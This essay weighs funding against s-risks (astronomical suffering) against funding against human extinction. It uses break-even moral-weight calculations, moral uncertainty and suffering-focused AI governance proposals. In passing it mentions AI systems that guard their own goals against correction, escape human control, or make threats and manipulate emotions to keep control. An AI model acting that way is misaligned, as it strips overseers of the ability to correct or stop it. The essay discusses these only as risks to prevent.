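Suppose a donor has a million dollars and can use it to make either human extinction or an s-risk slightly less likely. If neither project has side effects, the money does more good against the s-risk when

*a* × *S* × *w* > *b* × *V*.

On the left, *a* is the fall in the probability of the s-risk, *S* is the suffering it would cause, and *w* is the moral weight of a unit of that suffering compared with a unit of happiness. On the right, *b* is the fall in the probability of extinction and *V* is the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

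The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose extinction has a probability of 10%, the s-risk has a probability of 0.1%, and a million dollars would remove a thousandth of either risk. Then *b* is 10^-4 and *a* is 10^-6. Let *V* be 1, and suppose the s-risk would cause a tenth as many units of suffering as a good future would contain of happiness, so that *S* is 0.1. The two projects are equally good when

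*w* = (*b* × *V*) / (*a* × *S*) = 10^-4 / 10^-7 = 1,000.

With these figures, a donor who counts extreme suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness should fund the work on extinction, while one who counts it 2,000 times as heavily should fund the work on s-risks.

### Which input matters most

Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Change | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
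| The s-risk is ten times as likely (*a* = 10^-5) | 100 |
| The s-risk project works a hundred times less well (*a* = 10^-8) | 100,000 |
| The s-risk would cause ten times as much suffering (*S* = 1) | 100 |
| The extinction project works ten times less well (*b* = 10^-5) | 100 |
| The future is worth half as much (*V* = 0.5) | 500 |

A tenfold error in any input changes the break-even weight tenfold, so the inputs people know least about matter most. Shane Legg's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe ranges from 5% to 50%, which would change *b* by a factor of ten. Proposed rates for converting mild pain into extreme pain differ by a factor of two thousand, which makes *S* at least as uncertain. The most troublesome input is *a*, because nobody can be sure that a project makes an s-risk less likely.

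Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the s-risk by 10^-6 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then only 2 × 10^-7, and the break-even weight rises to 5,000. If the two chances are equal, no weight is high enough to justify the project. If the project is more likely to backfire than to work, a higher weight makes the project look worse.

Philosophers use *cluelessness* for this inability to foresee whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. DiGiovanni suggests looking for near-term events that could lock in conditions for a very long time, such as the creation of an AI that can defeat its rivals and protect its own goals. A donor then has to predict the next few decades instead of the next million years. But they still have to know which lasting conditions would lead to suffering, which DiGiovanni accepts may be very hard.

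A million dollars might also remove a larger share of an s-risk than of the risk of extinction. Althaus and Gloor pointed out that s-risks are neglected. Also, preventing torment may require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI, and cruel people may be easier to predict than an unfamiliar kind of machine. If the money removed ten times as large a share of the s-risk as of the extinction risk, the break-even weight would fall to 100.

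People can easily overestimate how neglected s-risks are, though, because neglectedness depends on all spending that reduces them, whatever the spender's motive. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation. Reducing it might make s-risks less likely, but many people already work on it because they want better government.

A weight below the break-even point can still change how much money each problem should get. Suppose each doubling of total spending on a risk reduces it by the same amount, and that the starting figures hold when the world spends equally on both. The best split is then *w* / 1,000 dollars on s-risks for every dollar on preventing extinction. With a weight of 1,000, half the money should go to s-risks. With a weight of 100, the share is about 9%, and with a weight of 10, about 1%. If the world spends less than 9% on s-risks, a donor with a weight of 100 should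 give to s-risk work until that share reaches 9%.

### What one values and what one expects

So far *V* has been fixed, but it depends on *w* too. If humanity survives, the s-risk might happen, so anyone who gives more weight to suffering has to value survival less. A 0.1% chance of 0.1 units of suffering is 0.0001 units in expectation, so

*V* = 1 − 0.0001*w*.

This correction lowers the break-even weight from 1,000 to about 909. At a weight of 10,000, *V* is zero, and survival is no better than extinction.

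In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus (2018) renames the two numbers that he and Gloor had used to judge whether survival is worthwhile. The *N-ratio* is a person's exchange rate between bad things and good ones, and the *E-ratio* is the ratio of good to bad that they expect in the future. The further someone's E-ratio is above their N-ratio, the more they should favour preventing extinction, and the further it is below, the more they should favour reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the future.

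Comparing someone's N-ratio with the E-ratio is a good way to judge whether survival is worth having, but not where the next dollar should go. In the example, the future contains 1 unit of happiness and 0.0001 units of suffering in expectation, so the E-ratio is 10,000. Someone with an N-ratio of 2,000 wants humanity to survive but should still fund the s-risk project, because 2,000 is above the threshold of 909. Althaus accepts that the framework is simplistic and that a real decision must also consider tractability and neglectedness.

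Distinguishing how heavily people weigh suffering from how much of it they expect helps explain why they disagree. Two donors may both support s-risk work, one because they give suffering great weight and the other because they expect a great deal of it. Proof that software can't be conscious would probably change the second donor's priorities, but it might not change those of someone with an N-ratio of a billion.

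Althaus proposed measuring N-ratios by asking people to imagine a utopia that also contains 100 people in extreme suffering, and to say how many happy inhabitants it would need before they would want to create it. Someone who answers 100,000 has a ratio of 1,000 happy people to each sufferer. But people may not have a single ratio. Althaus imagines Anna, who wants many years of flourishing for enduring a minute of torture but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. He suggested asking a few hundred people thirty such questions to check whether those who demand a lot of happiness in some of them also do so in the rest.

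The answers that Caviola and colleagues later collected aren't reliable exchange rates, but their averages are far from 1,000. A donor who needs a weight of 1,000 to justify a choice therefore can't claim to be following common opinion.

### When someone is unsure of the weight

Many people don't know how much weight suffering should have. A natural response is to average the possible weights according to how likely each one is to be right. Someone who gives 99% credence to a weight of 1 and 1% to a weight of a million gets

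0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001.

This donor is 99% sure that suffering deserves no extra weight, yet should act as if it deserved ten times more than the break-even weight. On the figures above, they should even judge extinction very slightly better than survival. Any nonzero credence in lexical priority makes the average weight infinite. This is fanaticism again, except that an improbable moral theory drives the result instead of an improbable outcome.

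The calculation also depends on an unstated choice of units. It assumes that happiness is worth the same on both theories and that suffering is a million times as bad on one of them. The same disagreement could also be expressed by treating suffering as equally bad on both theories and a unit of happiness as worth 1 on one and a millionth on the other. The average value of happiness is then about 0.99, and the weight on suffering is 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. The donor's credences are the same, but the weight falls from about 10,000 to about 1.

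Neither theory gives any reason to prefer one set of units. Each ranks outcomes on its own scale, and nothing outside the two theories shows how the scales line up. Philosophers have therefore proposed ways of *normalising* theories, which means stretching or shrinking each scale until they match at chosen points. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists several. Applied to this donor, three of them give very different weights, if the best possible future has as many units of happiness as the worst has of suffering:

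| What has the same size on both theories | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| The gap between the best possible future and an empty one | About 10,000 |
| The gap between the worst possible future and an empty one | 1.01 |
| The gap between the best and the worst possible futures | 1.02 |

According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, philosophers disagree about which method is right, and even about whether such comparisons mean anything. The paper also warns that some methods lead to fanatical conclusions, because for every extreme theory there is a more extreme one. Moral weights raise the same problem, since someone who takes a weight of a million seriously should presumably give a little credence to a billion and a trillion. Unless those credences shrink faster than the weights grow, the average weight has no upper limit.

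A *moral parliament* avoids averaging. The donor imagines a hundred delegates who debate and vote on what to do. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, so a theory with 1% credence gets one. A delegate for lexical priority has one vote, like any other. That delegate might give up any say over spending on pandemics in return for a ban on building software that could be in agony, if the others care less about the ban. A weakness of this method is that the result depends on the rules, since under simple majority voting the other ninety-nine delegates could ignore that one completely.

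Real people with different values can bargain in the same way. Suppose Maya cares only about preventing extinction, Omar cares only about preventing s-risks, and each has a million dollars. If each funds their favourite project, each gets 10 units of what they want. A third project costs a million dollars and produces 8 units for each of them. If they both fund it, and it works as well at twice the size, each gets 16. The gain can be larger when people would otherwise work against each other. In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies governments for space exploration while another lobbies against it, so both waste their money.

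Moral uncertainty may also favour s-risk work, because people disagree about what makes a future good but nearly all moral views condemn severe suffering. Preventing it is therefore a fairly safe choice. An opposing argument is that humanity's survival would let later generations think harder about ethics and, if they decide that suffering matters most, stop creating minds that might suffer.

This argument for survival is weaker than it looks, because thoughtful, compassionate people who are willing to change course would avoid most s-risks anyway. DiGiovanni points out that the dangerous futures tend to be those in which such people have lost control, perhaps to an AI or because settlers have spread too far apart to coordinate. Survival alone wouldn't give anyone the option of fixing those futures. Survival would still be valuable if later generations discovered a major new consideration,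 such as a strong reason to think that happy lives can make up for torment.

### Work that serves both aims

The break-even weight also depends on whether work to prevent extinction affects s-risks. Under the starting figures, with *V* fixed at 1, the break-even weight doubles to 2,000 if the extinction project also lowers the s-risk by half as much as the dedicated project does. If it lowers the s-risk just as much, the dedicated project is never better, whatever the weight. If it *raises* the s-risk by half as much, the break-even weight falls to about 670.

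Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, could reduce or increase s-risks. It would make an uncontrolled AI less likely, but it could also strengthen a cruel ruler or produce an AI whose goals are almost right but flawed in a way that causes great suffering. Even an AI with ordinary human values might spread conscious life through space without doing much about the misery in it. For these reasons, DiGiovanni thinks alignment isn't enough to prevent s-risks and that extra work on it may not reliably reduce them.

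Companies will try to align their AI systems whether or not altruists help, because customers want products that follow instructions. A donor who avoids alignment for fear of a near miss therefore wouldn't prevent one. Supporting the kinds of alignment that fail safely makes more sense. Developers could make sure people can still correct or switch off an AI after discovering a mistake. They could also avoid giving early systems a complete set of human values, and choose goals that wouldn't lead to torment if a bug reversed them.

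Some s-risks can be prevented without alignment. Someone who thinks humans will lose control of AI can still try to make it less spiteful or less reckless in bargaining. This may require only rough influence over its preferences, which could be easier than making it share human values.

Alignment researchers are well placed to find such safeguards because they know how developers build and train AI systems. Many people who have worked on s-risks came to the subject through ethics and know less about this. An alignment researcher could help without putting s-risks first, starting by checking whether a proposed training method would make the worst failures more likely.

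If AI systems can suffer, alignment work might itself harm them, since researchers deceive AI systems in tests, retrain them and delete them. A safety method that relied on distressing millions of copies of a conscious program would protect humans but increase suffering. Researchers can't rule this out because they have no reliable test for machine suffering.

Some measures make both extinction and deliberate cruelty less likely, so a donor can support them without deciding how much extra weight extreme suffering deserves. Agreements between AI companies could reduce the pressure to skip safety checks in order to release a system first. Better security would make it harder for a tyrant or a terrorist group to steal a powerful model. Checks within a company could keep one executive from taking control of it.

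### Where the aims come apart

Preventing pandemics and nuclear war is much less attractive to someone with a strict suffering-focused view. If a disaster would have wiped out humanity, preventing it makes it more likely that people will settle space, with the risks that brings. If some people would have survived, the effect is harder to judge. They might have rebuilt civilisation and developed AI later, perhaps with crueller values or less stable governments, in which case preventing the disaster could reduce s-risks. For anyone who gives suffering a moderate weight, the lives at stake remain a strong reason to prevent such disasters.

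Research on bargaining between AI systems mostly helps prevent extreme suffering rather than extinction. One idea is to give an AI a *surrogate goal* by training it to respond to threats against something worthless, such as a collection of digital tokens, as it would to threats against people. A rival could then pressure the AI by threatening the tokens, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried out the threat. This would do little to stop an AI from killing everyone for its own reasons. It also works only if rivals believe that the AI will respond to threats against the tokens.

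Another approach is to stop people from creating minds that could suffer. The essay *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that this doesn't require a complete ban, and favours a mix of measures to prevent people from creating such minds and to protect any that do exist. This could prevent a great deal of suffering if software can be conscious, but it wouldn't protect humans from a powerful AI that feels nothing.

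Persuading people to care about animals and software could reduce suffering in many possible futures. But DiGiovanni notes that people who value such minds may want to create more of them, some of which could have miserable lives. This wider concern could also make a near miss worse, because an AI trained to care about more kinds of minds could, after an error, harm more kinds of minds. Campaigners can reduce this danger by emphasising the prevention of suffering over the value of creating more minds.

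The choice isn't only between s-risks and extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* criticises the rule of thumb that people who care about the long-term future should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes. It divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

benefit = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (usual value of the future) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (change in the value of the future).

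The paper's main example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable by restricting freedom and diversity. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without this government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it, so people would do better to accept the 1% risk. The argument applies equally to suffering. A measure that prevents extinction may not be worthwhile if it gives a lasting advantage to a ruler who tolerates torment.

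Work on institutions that may become permanent could therefore compete with both causes. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests making major treaties expire unless countries renew them, temporarily banning claims on resources in space, and preventing any single company or country from controlling advanced AI. These measures would give people more time to notice that some minds were suffering. The main doubt is whether such rules would last, since those with the most to gain from breaking them may also be the most powerful.

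*Beyond Existential Risk* also shows how a huge effective weight on suffering can arise without anyone choosing one. Many people feel that a happy, peaceful solar system would already be close to the best possible future, so making it ten times larger would add little value. Hardly anyone thinks that making a hell ten times larger would add little to its badness. Humans or their successors could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If one system is enough to bring goodness close to its limit, but badness keeps growing with every system added, a chance of slightly more than 1 in 10^22 of the worst future makes survival bad on balance. The paper treats this as a problem for capping goodness. It also means that people who find such a cap plausible may be giving suffering far more weight than they think.

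### Proposals to put suffering on the agenda

Several recent proposals would make suffering an explicit concern of AI policy. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that governance has largely overlooked suffering. Jonathan Leighton, the director of OPIS, makes a wider case in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, which includes dying patients who can't get morphine.

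Leighton and Veldran divide the dangers into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that has faithfully adopted society's flawed values. In the third and most distinctive category, an AI that shared most people's present attitudes might expand factory farming for ever, even though its developers would have succeeded by the usual technical standard. Leighton and Veldran ask governments and developers to prioritise preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep humans responsibly in control, and cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values.

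The proposal covers so much that it gives little help with priorities. Its scenarios include unemployment, addictive products and workplace surveillance alongside the torment of digital minds. They also include the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life, which could be painless. Assessing an AI system's effect on suffering would require comparing these harms, and the available scales produce very different results. Governments would also have to agree on which values count as compassionate. A narrower requirement, such as reporting any use of AI that confines more animals or makes their confinement harsher, would be easier to enforce but would leave out most of the scenarios.

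The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* is more cautious. It recommends taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything else, and building a field of suffering-focused AI governance. People in this field would look for where AI is likely to affect suffering most and where extra effort would help. They would also check whether existing policies, which governments usually adopt for reasons such as security or economic stability, reduce suffering too. The Center also suggests research on artificial suffering, cooperation between AI systems, and ways to prevent the worst failures.

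Several objections have been raised to concentrating on AI. Commercial and military competition may leave altruists little influence, AI already gets a lot of attention, and it isn't clear which policies would help. Even a pause in AI development could have bad side effects. These objections are serious, but they are weaker for neglected topics within AI, such as machine suffering, than for AI as a whole.

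The Center also mentions doubts about whether current methods will lead to very powerful AI soon, but those doubts now look weaker. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, measured mostly on software tasks. Fast progress is a reason to act sooner, but it is also a problem for the Center's plan, because a new field may take years to influence policy.

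*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that campaigners should shift their message to suffering, because warnings of extinction haven't slowed AI companies down. They should ask business leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their estimate of the chance of extinction. Fear of hell persuaded medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and go on crusades, and the essay suggests that imagining their own children in endless pain might persuade today's leaders to show restraint. It accepts that s-risks are less likely than extinction.

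One reader replied that s-risks are also more speculative, and that comparing them with hell would make people dismiss the whole subject as religion in scientific language. The reader also pointed out that many people who see climate change as an extinction threat do campaign against it. The essayist answered that religious associations might help with the Trump administration, and that politicians seem to stop listening when anyone mentions extinction. Neither had experimental evidence, although researchers could easily gather some by showing officials or voters different warnings and comparing how much regulation they then support.

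The historical example is weaker than it seems because medieval nobles feared going to hell themselves, whereas most victims of an s-risk might be strangers, animals or software. The crusades also show that fear of hell can lead people to do terrible things. And publicity about torment could lead people who want to make threats to threaten torment.

The essay also proposes a rule against building AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering. Almost any powerful AI could do that if misused, so regulators would have to ban nearly all of them or interpret the rule narrowly. The rule would also not protect animals or conscious software. The essay also suggests treating a system as having already failed if it makes threats or manipulates people's emotions to keep control. This is more practical because testers can observe that behaviour without estimating the probability of an s-risk.

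### What governments and companies have adopted

*The Animal Gap in AI Governance* describes an analysis by Stewart and Ronen Bar, which found that international AI frameworks mostly ignore animals or treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem. The only national exception Stewart knows of is Serbia, whose 2023 ethical guidelines recognise that animals can suffer and call for AI in harmony with their wellbeing. Stewart calls this reference vague and minimal. It concerns animal welfare in general and sets no limit on the risk of vast suffering.

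The European Union has a stronger legal basis for action. Article 13 of one of its founding treaties requires policymakers to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings, including in policies on technology. Stewart wants the EU to ban AI systems that directly inflict suffering on animals, and to amend its AI Act so that companies must assess risks to them. But factory farming continues in Europe despite the treaty, so a duty to consider animal welfare may achieve little without specific bans.

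Companies have begun to consider the welfare of AI systems. 80,000 Hours describes Kyle Fish as Anthropic's first model welfare officer. But a company can employ someone to study whether its AI has experiences that matter without promising to act on the findings or set limits on suffering. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By that definition, the torment of a trillion conscious programs would count only if it also caused human or economic harm on that scale. To cover such cases, a company could commit to stop running a system that showed specified signs of distress, but it would first need to decide which signs to trust.
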